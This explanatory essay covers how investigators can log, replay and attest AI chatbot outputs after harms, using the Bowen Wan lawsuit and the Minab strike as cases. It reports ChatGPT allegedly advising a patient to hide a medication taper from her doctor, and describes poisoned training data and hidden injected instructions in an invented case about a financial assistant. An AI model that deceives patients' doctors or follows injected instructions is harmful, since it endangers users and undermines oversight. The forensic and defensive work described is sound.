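An investigator should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, even if more durable evidence looks more useful. But an investigator who arrives a week after a death is too late to collect the first four layers. Nobody can recover the context, for instance, unless the company's software saved a copy when sending it to the model. The list is therefore more useful for writing a logging rule than for opening a case.

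Accelerator memory is the hardest record to save, but investigators may need it least, because they can largely recalculate its contents from the exact context, the weights and the settings. They cannot recover a lost context this way, so a logging rule should give priority to saving the context.

The durable evidence poses a different problem for investigators because it stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer has the training data and can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and can rule out some explanations, so it reaches medium confidence. A regulator with only the harmful outputs can show that the assistant misbehaved but not why, and the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator asks.

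The example is invented, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. But Wan's parents are in much the same position as the regulator, because they have the messages while OpenAI has almost everything that could explain them.

### What the law requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they worked. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

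No company has to obey these articles yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including these, until December 2027 at the earliest.

Even then, the articles won't require much of a general chatbot, which usually isn't a high-risk system. Article 12 requires systems to log "events", which could allow a system to record an error or a login without saving the context. It specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

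Six months is also too short. Wan's parents sued 257 days after her probable date of death. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only six months, those from her last days would have been deleted in August, more than two months before the lawsuit, unless somebody had told the company to preserve them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, but that duty doesn't require them to keep detailed records. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which asks for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that logs very little can truthfully say that it can't reconstruct much of that chain.

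Voluntary promises don't fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that many mentioned logs of prompts, but only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI's framework mentions a response plan without explaining how it works. These documents don't cover everything companies do internally, but outsiders can't rely on practices that a company hasn't described.

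### Why people might not want the records to exist

Few people would want a stranger to read what Wan typed into ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, she asked about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. She also pasted in a reply from her doctor, who hadn't chosen to share anything with OpenAI. A log like this could help explain a death, but a blackmailer or an abusive partner could also use it. If people know that a company keeps everything they type, some may not ask about an overdose, even when the chatbot would have told them to call an ambulance.

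European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data that a company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. Legislators could therefore require companies to keep chatbot logs despite requests to delete them, but they would have to justify how long the logs are kept. The law doesn't protect the data of the dead in the same way, though a dead user's messages may contain many facts about living people.

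Some business customers avoid the problem with zero-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes inputs and outputs as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer these contracts to approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who qualifies. A hospital has a good reason not to leave patients' messages with a technology company, but that reason doesn't apply to records the hospital keeps itself. A contract could allow the developer to delete its copy only if the deployer keeps one.

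A copyright lawsuit showed how the need for records can conflict with users' privacy. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for using their articles, and wanted to know whether users were getting those articles from ChatGPT. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days, even though those users had nothing to do with the case. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September.

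The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A chat would identify Wan without her name if it showed that the user was an epileptic software engineer from a village in China who had just lost her job at Amazon.

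The preservation order was so broad partly because nobody could know in advance which chats would matter. An investigator of one death can name the account it needs, but when a defect affects many people, the investigator can't know which chats will matter either. It should normally ask for a small sample of conversations on the relevant subject before asking for more.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

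The simplest compromise is for the company to delete logs quickly unless somebody asks it to keep them (a "legal hold"). When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. American courts already expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

This protects most users well, but it depends on someone connecting the harm with the chatbot in time. Suppose OpenAI kept full logs for 30 days and an investigator sent a hold on 1 March, about two weeks after the family friend found Wan's body. The hold would have saved records from 30 January onward. It would have missed the conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly advised her, before her appointment on 29 January, not to tell the doctor about her plan.

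Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when a system does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. Helping with changes to medication would be an obvious addition. But the company would need software to pick out these conversations, and the software would miss some. Keeping them longer would also create an archive of the most sensitive chats, which would be valuable to a thief.

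Users can keep their own copies of conversations. The AI Incident Database includes an SFGATE report about a young man named Sam, whose mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the news site his ChatGPT logs after his death. In the logs, replies about drugs were curt and cautious in 2023, but over the next 18 months they came to include specific doses and plans for binges. The public could learn this without the AI company's cooperation. But a family may not be able to unlock a phone, and a user's copy doesn't contain the hidden instructions or the filter decisions. The company might also claim that someone had altered the copy.

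Hashes can settle disputes over whether a copy of a conversation is genuine. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. If OpenAI hashed each message when it was sent and deposited the hashes with an outside body, a family could later show that its copy was genuine, even if OpenAI had deleted its own. OpenAI could also add a long random number to each message before hashing it and give that number to the user, so that someone with only the hash couldn't work out a short message by testing guesses. Each hash can also incorporate the one before it, which makes it possible to detect a removed entry. Hashes can't show that the record was complete or accurate to begin with, and they can't help with filter decisions that a company never logged.

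Encrypted escrow would go further by keeping the full record of each reply. The company would encrypt the record and split the key between itself and an independent body, so that neither could read the record alone. An investigator would need an order to combine the two parts, and destroying the key after a fixed period would make the record unreadable. This could preserve the whole context for a year without letting OpenAI's staff browse it. But it would create an enormous store of private conversations, and a government that disliked the safeguards could change the law and demand both parts of the key. People who had deleted a chat might reasonably feel cheated to learn that an encrypted copy still existed.

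Much of the conflict goes away if companies keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. Hidden instructions, version identifiers, sampling settings and change logs usually contain little or nothing about any one user, and the same set may apply to millions of conversations. Companies could keep these for several years with little effect on anyone's privacy. They could keep messages, memories and filter decisions for a short period by default, and longer under a legal hold. In Wan's case, her parents could have supplied the messages and OpenAI the instructions and versions, and an investigator could have matched them using hashes and timestamps. The filter decisions might still have been lost. That risk seems acceptable for ordinary chats, but there is a good case for escrow when a company sells a system specifically to give medical advice.

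### The Minab strike

All of these arrangements assume that someone knows the AI system was involved. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's article *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

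Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Amodei's answer is alarming but plausible. A developer whose model runs inside a customer's secret systems may never see the inputs or outputs, so the customer has the only useful log. In Wan's case, everyone knows which conversation to examine. At Minab, an investigator would first have to find out whether any model output had influenced the choice of target, and a log of selected outputs can't rule out such influence. The military would need to have recorded every request to the model and linked each target to the outputs people used to choose it. A chain of hashes would reveal whether someone had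 removed an entry.

If Claude had played a part, the date of each document it received would matter most. The dates would help show whether the model had accurately summarised an old report about the building, passing on an error in the intelligence, or had made its own error by leaving out a warning about a school. The log should also show what the human reviewer saw and for how long. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, but "a human makes the final decision" could still describe anything from an hour's study to a single click.

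The military couldn't publish such a log or hand it to an ordinary regulator, so the investigator would need security clearance and a legal right to access the system. Anthropic could require customers to keep a full log as a condition of using Claude, but a customer that refused could switch to another developer, so legislation would have to impose the requirement.

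## Reproducing an output that was produced partly by chance

Suppose a chatbot told a patient to stop taking lamotrigine that day, and investigators have the complete record behind the reply and the model version that wrote it. The obvious next step is a "replay", running the recorded context through that version again. The first replay produces a sensible warning against stopping abruptly. That doesn't show that the model is safe, because the next replay could still produce the dangerous reply.

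### The probability of a reply

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens in turn:

P(reply | context) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the context, p₂ is the probability of the second given the context and the first token, and so on. The product shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If a reply has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A harmless reply of the same length would be about as improbable, so a tiny probability doesn't mean that a reply was unusual.

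The harm rate, which is the share of replies that are harmful when one model version answers the same context many times, is more useful. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all possible harmful replies. "You can stop today" and "There's no need to taper" are different texts with the same danger, so both count toward the harm rate. The rate can be 30% even when each exact wording is almost impossible.

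Both quantities depend on a setting called temperature. The model first gives each token a raw score, z, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula for token i at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Suppose a reply begins "You should stop the drug" and only three tokens can follow. With invented scores, the probabilities would be:

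| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "gradually" | 5 | 88.1% | 72.1% | 57.4% |
| "only" | 4 | 11.9% | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| "today" | 1 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

If the company had used a temperature of 2 and investigators replayed this context at 0.5, they would see "today" about 1/260 as often as they should. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, which could reduce the chance of "today" to zero.

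### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The same context often produces different text even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score. The differences come from the way computers round numbers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the problem using a simplified computer that keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,253.4, which this computer rounds to 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Real computers keep more digits but have the same weakness. A program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets zero, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

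Running a model involves an enormous number of additions, which a graphics chip divides among many small processors. Thinking Machines Lab found that answers vary mainly because the chip doesn't always divide the additions the same way. A server handles requests from several users together, in a "batch", and the chip may divide its sums differently for a batch of three than for a batch of thirty. The lab also found that a common explanation, that answers depend on which processor happens to finish first, is mostly wrong, because a chip that repeats the same work normally gets the same numbers.

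The number of people using the service at that moment can change the rounding, although the other users' words don't enter the reply. The change is usually too small to notice. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token it chose.

Another source of variation, besides batching, is that successive requests may go to different chips, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the choice of part can depend on the other requests in the batch, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends measuring token probabilities across repeated runs as well as comparing the texts, because the probabilities can shift before any word changes.

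In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported an experiment showing how much a model's replies can vary even at temperature zero. It gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a model can also come to a near tie between words like "reduce" and "stop", where the choice changes the meaning of the reply.

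### Making replies repeatable, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the chip routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 replies came out identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the ordinary routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

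Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the company's work.

Making some replies repeatable can also slow down replies for people who don't need repeatability. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a batch of 11 requests in which only one had to be repeatable, and the output of the whole batch fell by 56%. Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast routines but controls the shape of the work they receive, and it produced 15% to 324% more output than the approach that replaces the routines.

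The existing modes also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' raw scores, down to the last digit, while varying how the server processed the same text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every test and SGLang's passed in one of two configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some tests in every configuration. Qin and colleagues wrote their own program, proved mathematically that it meets their definition of repeatability, and found no mismatch in 5,488 comparisons, but it is still slower than the ordinary modes. They point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and many mismatches may be too small to change a word.

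Such a mode helps investigators only if the company was already using it when the model wrote the harmful reply. Investigators who switch it on afterwards will get the same text every time, but that text may differ from the harmful reply. They would also need the same software and type of chip. A law could require every chatbot to run this way, but the slowdown would affect millions of conversations that nobody will investigate. The requirement makes more sense for a system that issues prescriptions, where there are fewer conversations and more at stake in each.

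### Checking whether the model wrote the logged reply

To reproduce a reply, investigators can try to regenerate the identical text, replay the prompt many times and measure how often the reply is harmful, or score the logged text by running it through the preserved weights to calculate how likely the model was to produce it.

Regenerating the identical text mainly shows whether a log is genuine. This can nearly work even at a high temperature if the log includes the random seed, because the same seed gives the same choices, apart from the effects of small rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues use the seed in a method that doesn't require the whole reply to match. They feed the logged reply into a trusted copy of the model and check, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens match. Each check uses the logged text up to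 that point, so one mismatch doesn't affect later checks.

The method can also reveal that a company ran a different model from the one it named. Companies sometimes compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves money but changes the model's behaviour. In tests, Karvonen and colleagues detected one heavy form of compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

Sometimes the weights are fine and the software around them is faulty. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and systematically stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their replies. If investigators replayed one of those conversations on corrected software, the problem would disappear, and they might wrongly conclude that the user had been unlucky. They should replay it first on the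 original software, bugs included, and then on the corrected version.

A logged reply can be scored without the seed. The software processes the context and the reply together and records the probability of each token in the reply. This is faster than generating a new reply because the software can process many tokens at once. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, to avoid extremely small numbers.

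Suppose a company's March version gives the harmful reply a score of −180, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸. That figure is useless on its own because every long reply has a tiny probability. But if the April version gives the same reply a score of −195, the reply was e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times more likely under the March version. A company that insists the April version produced it would need to explain that difference. Investigators should also score other replies that they know each version produced, since a third version may have produced the harmful one and the two scores alone would not reveal that.

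A good score doesn't prove that a model wrote a text. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about a related technique, in which a company stores compact "fingerprints" of the model's internal calculations. A dishonest company could write a harmless reply by hand, run it through the model and present the resulting fingerprints as evidence. These would show only that the model could have processed the reply, not that it generated it. The seed makes forgery much harder, because the forged words would also have to match the model's random choices.

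Investigators can also compute the probability of the same reply in two contexts, such as with and without a stored note about the patient. If the note makes the reply a thousand times more likely, it influenced the wording, but it may not have influenced the dangerous advice. A note containing the patient's nickname would greatly raise the probability of any reply that used the nickname, whatever the medical advice. It therefore helps to compare the probabilities token by token and find where the reply turned dangerous, such as the choice between "gradually" and "today".

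### How many replays are enough

Suppose investigators replay the lamotrigine conversation 300 times and get no harmful replies. If the true harm rate were 1%, the chance of getting none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at roughly 1%. Because so many people use chatbots, even a rate below 1% could mean many harmful replies.

If the true rate of harmful replies were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 300 replays would be 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. The test would almost certainly miss a problem that could still affect a hundred people in every million. Investigators would need about 30,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

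Investigators shouldn't add the original harmful reply to the count and report a rate of 1 in 301. They chose this conversation because something went wrong in it, so it isn't a random draw. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

Doctors could judge 300 replies themselves, but for 30,000 they would need another model to read them first, and its false alarms could easily outnumber the harmful replies. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, investigators would expect three harmful replies among the 30,000. A judging model that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would add about 30 false alarms. Doctors could check every flagged reply, but they wouldn't see any harmful replies that the model had passed as safe.

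Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a small test can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

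They also offer a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal calculations, sample replies from that version, and correct for its higher rate of harmful replies. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful replies out of 500, and each of those replies is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, so the 50 together count as 0.05, and the original model's estimated harm rate is 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000.

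The real calculation gives each reply its own correction. Angell and colleagues report that it can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They report that it also works for flattery and invented facts, which are closer to what goes wrong in medical conversations. Investigators would need the model's weights to use the method. Because it was tested on small models, they should check it against ordinary replays before relying on it for a large commercial one.

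A precise harm rate for one context can still mislead, because small changes in wording can change the rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. One question about spreading xenophobia got a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about once in a million tries. A rewording with the same meaning got a harmful answer in 19% of tries. Investigators should replay the exact context to explain what happened to one patient, but to find out how much danger other patients are in, they should also replay versions in which the patient asks the same question in different words.

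The risk of getting a dangerous answer also depends on how many times a person asks. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), The New York Times found that Bowen Wan raised concerns about tapering off her medication at least 158 times. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous, somebody who asked 158 times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The answers she received weren't independent, so this isn't an estimate of what happened to her. But worried people ask again, and a harm rate per reply can greatly understate their risk.

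### Removing one element at a time

Investigators can also use replays to test causes. If they remove one element of the context and the harm rate falls sharply, that element probably contributed. They can't run this experiment on a doctor, because nobody can make the doctor take the same phone call again without the patient's notes.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot told a patient to stop lamotrigine at once. Its context included a hidden instruction to keep answers short, a stored note that the patient hates being told to see a doctor, and an outdated web page about tapering. Investigators replay each version of the context 1,000 times, with these invented results:

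| Context | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- |
| Complete record | 240 |
| Without the hidden instruction | 235 |
| Without the web page | 150 |
| Without the stored note | 60 |
| A new conversation with only the question and the note | 8 |

The hidden instruction seems to have made no difference, because chance alone would often produce a gap of 20 or so between two sets of 1,000 replays. The web page made the advice worse, and the note had the largest effect. But the note does little in a new conversation, so it must have worked in combination with something else. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imaginary case of the financial assistant, the firm runs a similar test and finds that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself.

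At most 60 of the 240 harmful replies would have occurred without the note, so there is at least a 75% chance that this patient would not have received a harmful reply without it. If the numbers are accurate, that would satisfy the balance of probabilities, the standard that coroners and medical tribunals use. It wouldn't show that the reply caused the patient's death, which depends on medical evidence and on what the patient would have done without the reply.

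Removing one element at a time can miss a cause when two elements have the same effect. If the note and an earlier message both said that the patient distrusted doctors, removing either one might leave the harm rate at 24%, and neither would appear to be a cause. Investigators should therefore remove suspicious elements together as well as separately. Ten elements allow 1,024 combinations, so investigators can't test them all. It is also safer to replace an element with something neutral than to delete it, since a gap in the middle of a conversation may itself affect the reply.

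Rare harms are much harder to trace this way. If removing a note cut the harm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, then 100,000 replays of each context would produce about ten harmful replies with the note and five without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, though importance sampling would help.

In Wan's case, one thing to remove would be any memory ChatGPT had stored from 2025. *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that when her doctor questioned her request for a very low dose of an antidepressant, ChatGPT advised her to accept the 5-milligram tablets and privately cut them into quarters. If a memory of this was in the context when she asked about lamotrigine in January, it might have made a private taper look like her normal way of managing her medicines. Replays with and without the memory could test that.

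### Long conversations and changing tools

Replaying a single reply is fairly simple because everything before it stays fixed. In a long conversation, however, the model itself wrote much of that fixed text. Suppose that on Monday ChatGPT proposed a schedule for stopping a drug, and on Friday it encouraged the patient to follow that schedule. If investigators replay only Friday's reply, Monday's schedule is already in the context, so they may find a high rate of harmful replies without learning why the model proposed the schedule.

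They could restart the conversation on Monday, but the recorded messages would soon stop fitting. If the model warns the patient this time, her next recorded message, in which she thanks it for the schedule, no longer makes sense, and somebody has to invent what she would have said. Angell and colleagues suggest having a second model play the user, and show how to extend their calculation to cover both sides of the conversation. They haven't tested this, because they limited their experiments to single questions.

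The result would depend heavily on the simulated patient. The chatbot will look safe if the patient accepts the first warning and dangerous if the patient keeps pressing for a schedule. Investigators could train a convincing imitation on Wan's messages, but it would still be a guess about how she would have reacted to advice she never received. Her family might also object to a company or a regulator building a copy of her. Investigators could instead test several simulated patients, from compliant to stubborn, and report the range of harm rates.

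A more modest approach is to stop the real conversation at several points and regenerate only the next reply. Suppose the harm rate is 1% in the first week, 5% in the second and 60% after the patient writes that her doctor doesn't care about her. Investigators could see that something changed at that message without simulating the patient, and could then remove the message to check. This method can't show how the whole conversation would have gone, but it relies only on what people and the model actually wrote.

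Tools cause a similar problem. If a chatbot searched the web in January, the same search in November may return different pages. Investigators can give it the recorded results instead, but because of sampling, the chatbot may search for something that has no recorded results. They could give it a saved copy of the relevant pages, or stop each replay at the first unrecorded search and report how many replays ended there. Stopping is more honest but may discard the most interesting replays. When a tool can order drugs or send messages, investigators also need to replace it with a harmless imitation, or a replay could send a real prescription to a pharmacy.

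### Whether a rare bad reply is an error or an accepted risk

Suppose the investigators find that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about lamotrigine once in 10,000 conversations. The company says that no model is perfect and that this one helped the other 9,999 people. The patient's family says that no competent doctor would have given such advice. Both arguments are reasonable, and medicine offers some guidance because it has to deal both with rare harms that occur even when care is good and with errors that no competent doctor would make.

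Lamotrigine can cause a serious and occasionally fatal rash. According to its US label, the rash affects up to about 0.3% of adults. Doctors prescribe the drug anyway because uncontrolled seizures are dangerous too. The rash is a known complication, and a doctor isn't at fault simply because a patient gets it. A regulator would look at whether the drug was a reasonable choice, whether the doctor reduced the risk by starting with a low dose and raising it slowly, and whether the doctor acted promptly when the rash appeared. The doctor should also have warned the patient. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives.

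Operating on the wrong leg is much rarer than the rash, but no surgeon could call it a known complication, because it isn't a risk of an operation done well. Simple checks beforehand can usually prevent it. Whether something is an error therefore depends on whether good practice would have avoided it, not on how rare it is.

Dangerous advice from a chatbot has features of both. Nobody yet knows how to build a general chatbot that never gives a bad answer, and one that refused every question about medicines would also hurt people, including some it would otherwise have warned not to stop a drug abruptly. But nobody benefits from the answer that tells a patient to stop at once. The rash comes from the same drug that controls the seizures, whereas a developer can often block one kind of bad advice without losing the chatbot's other answers.

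Judging the company's decisions makes more sense than asking whether the model was careless on the 10,000th occasion. The company chose to release this version and to keep it running. Investigators can ask whether it had estimated the harm rate, what it could have done to reduce the rate, and how quickly it responded to reports. Suppose a filter would have stopped 90 of the 100 dangerous replies in a million conversations, but would also have wrongly interrupted 1,000 harmless conversations. A company that knew this and left the filter off would struggle to describe those 90 replies as an accepted risk. The remaining ten might fairly be called an accepted risk, at least until somebody found a better filter.

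It is becoming less plausible for companies to argue that a harm was too rare to find before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad response, then used the highest probabilities to predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many questions. Developers also have the model weights, which importance sampling requires. The argument is still somewhat plausible for harms that emerge only after weeks of conversation, because those are much harder to test for.

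Consent is the weakest part of the comparison for the companies. A doctor can tell a patient about the rash, roughly how likely it is and what the first signs are. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes contains no such information, and a user can't knowingly accept a risk that the company hasn't measured. Even a precise figure would be of limited use, because people who ask a chatbot about epilepsy drugs often don't know enough to recognise a dangerous reply.

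When the harm rate is high, these distinctions hardly matter. A doctor who gave dangerous advice to one patient in four couldn't call it a complication, and neither could a company whose model did the same. WPXI reports that ChatGPT sometimes told Wan to talk to her doctors and trust them, but that most of the time it didn't. The share of replies that left this advice out isn't a harm rate, because a reply can omit it without being dangerous. But if replays of her January conversations regularly produced schedules for stopping lamotrigine and reassurance about possible seizures, OpenAI would have to defend its model's normal behavior in such a conversation.

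## Access to the model version that caused the harm

Replays work only if investigators can run the model version that wrote the harmful reply. Usually the developer has the only copy, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model before anyone investigates. Bowen Wan's parents sued over replies from a model that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT more than eight months earlier.

### Three levels of access

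An investigator who has only the outputs can read the replies and, if the service is still running, ask it more questions. An investigator with deployment records also has the logs, the hidden instructions, the document store and the history of tool use. An investigator with the weights and the training data can examine the model itself and try to trace how it came to behave as it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the hidden instructions.

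In their example of the financial firm, the assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product eventually also makes a transaction that nobody authorised, despite automatic checks. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document, malicious instructions hidden in something the model read, a model update or a weak check. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
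| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned training examples caused the steering | High |
| Firm | Logs, instructions, document store, tool records | A suspicious document doesn't cause the behaviour by itself, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Transcripts and a version name | The assistant did systematic harm, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

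The regulator could train an imitation of the assistant and study that, but a fault in the imitation might not exist in the original.

"High" confidence deserves some suspicion here. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour back to training data are often approximate and hard for outsiders to repeat. The developer also has an interest in the answer, because poisoned examples make it look partly like a victim, while a flaw in its own training methods would be entirely its fault. The developer is the best-informed investigator but also the least independent, so a public body needs enough access to check the developer's account.

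### Why a version name isn't enough

Companies often change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, it sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

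The monitoring detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, including a dated version of GPT-4o monitored from June to December 2025. It did detect a change in the GPT-4o served through Microsoft's Azure. These services are for software developers, so investigators can infer little from the result about the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI can change the instructions and settings separately.

The model behind a name can also change. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, a newer model twice the size. The company announced the switch in its public changelog, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting it from outside. A clinic that hadn't read the changelog could have kept recording the old name.

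Some products choose a model for each message. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. An investigator therefore can't assume that GPT-4o wrote every reply in a conversation that Wan began with GPT-4o. The same weights can also behave differently on different servers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, so two people using it at the same time could have received replies of different quality.

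Resellers add the possibility of fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. Of 24 model services tested, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but only about 37% through three resellers. If a clinic's chatbot used one of these resellers and gave a patient dangerous advice, an investigator who trusted the advertised model name might spend months examining Google's model when a different one had written the reply.

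### Version attestation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators lack "model version attestation", which they define as a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and surrounding software that produced it. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems but doesn't define such a mechanism.

A basic scheme could work as follows:

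1. Before releasing a version, the developer calculates a hash of the weights and deposits it with an outside body.
2. When a server loads the model, it calculates the hash again.
3. For each reply, the server signs a short record containing the time and the hashes of the weights, the context and the reply.
4. After an incident, investigators hash the copy of the weights that the developer kept. If the result matches the signed record, they have the right copy.

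Depositing a hash reveals nothing about the weights. But hashes show only whether two versions are identical, not how similar they are. The record must also cover the model's hidden instructions. The May 2025 change to Grok's instructions was one of three such incidents that year, and a hash of the weights alone would not have detected any of them.

Signed receipts are useful to an investigator, even though a dishonest company could sign a false one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) dismisses them for this reason, as statements by the party under suspicion. But the company has to sign before it knows which replies will matter, and it can't change its account after a death. To hide a substitution, it would have to falsify records in advance, probably for many customers, and hope that no employee ever reported it.

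Some newer chips run a program in a sealed area and sign evidence of what ran there, which makes it harder to lie about which model version was used. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once per run and hashes every input and output as it goes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar design that also covers the hidden instructions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds the result of a safety test, so that users can check that the version answering them is the one that was tested.

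According to *Beyond Training* (2026), companies could comply within two to three years with a law requiring this, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documentation currently mentions offering it. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the method also shifts trust to the chipmaker. It works only on certain graphics chips, not on the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon make.

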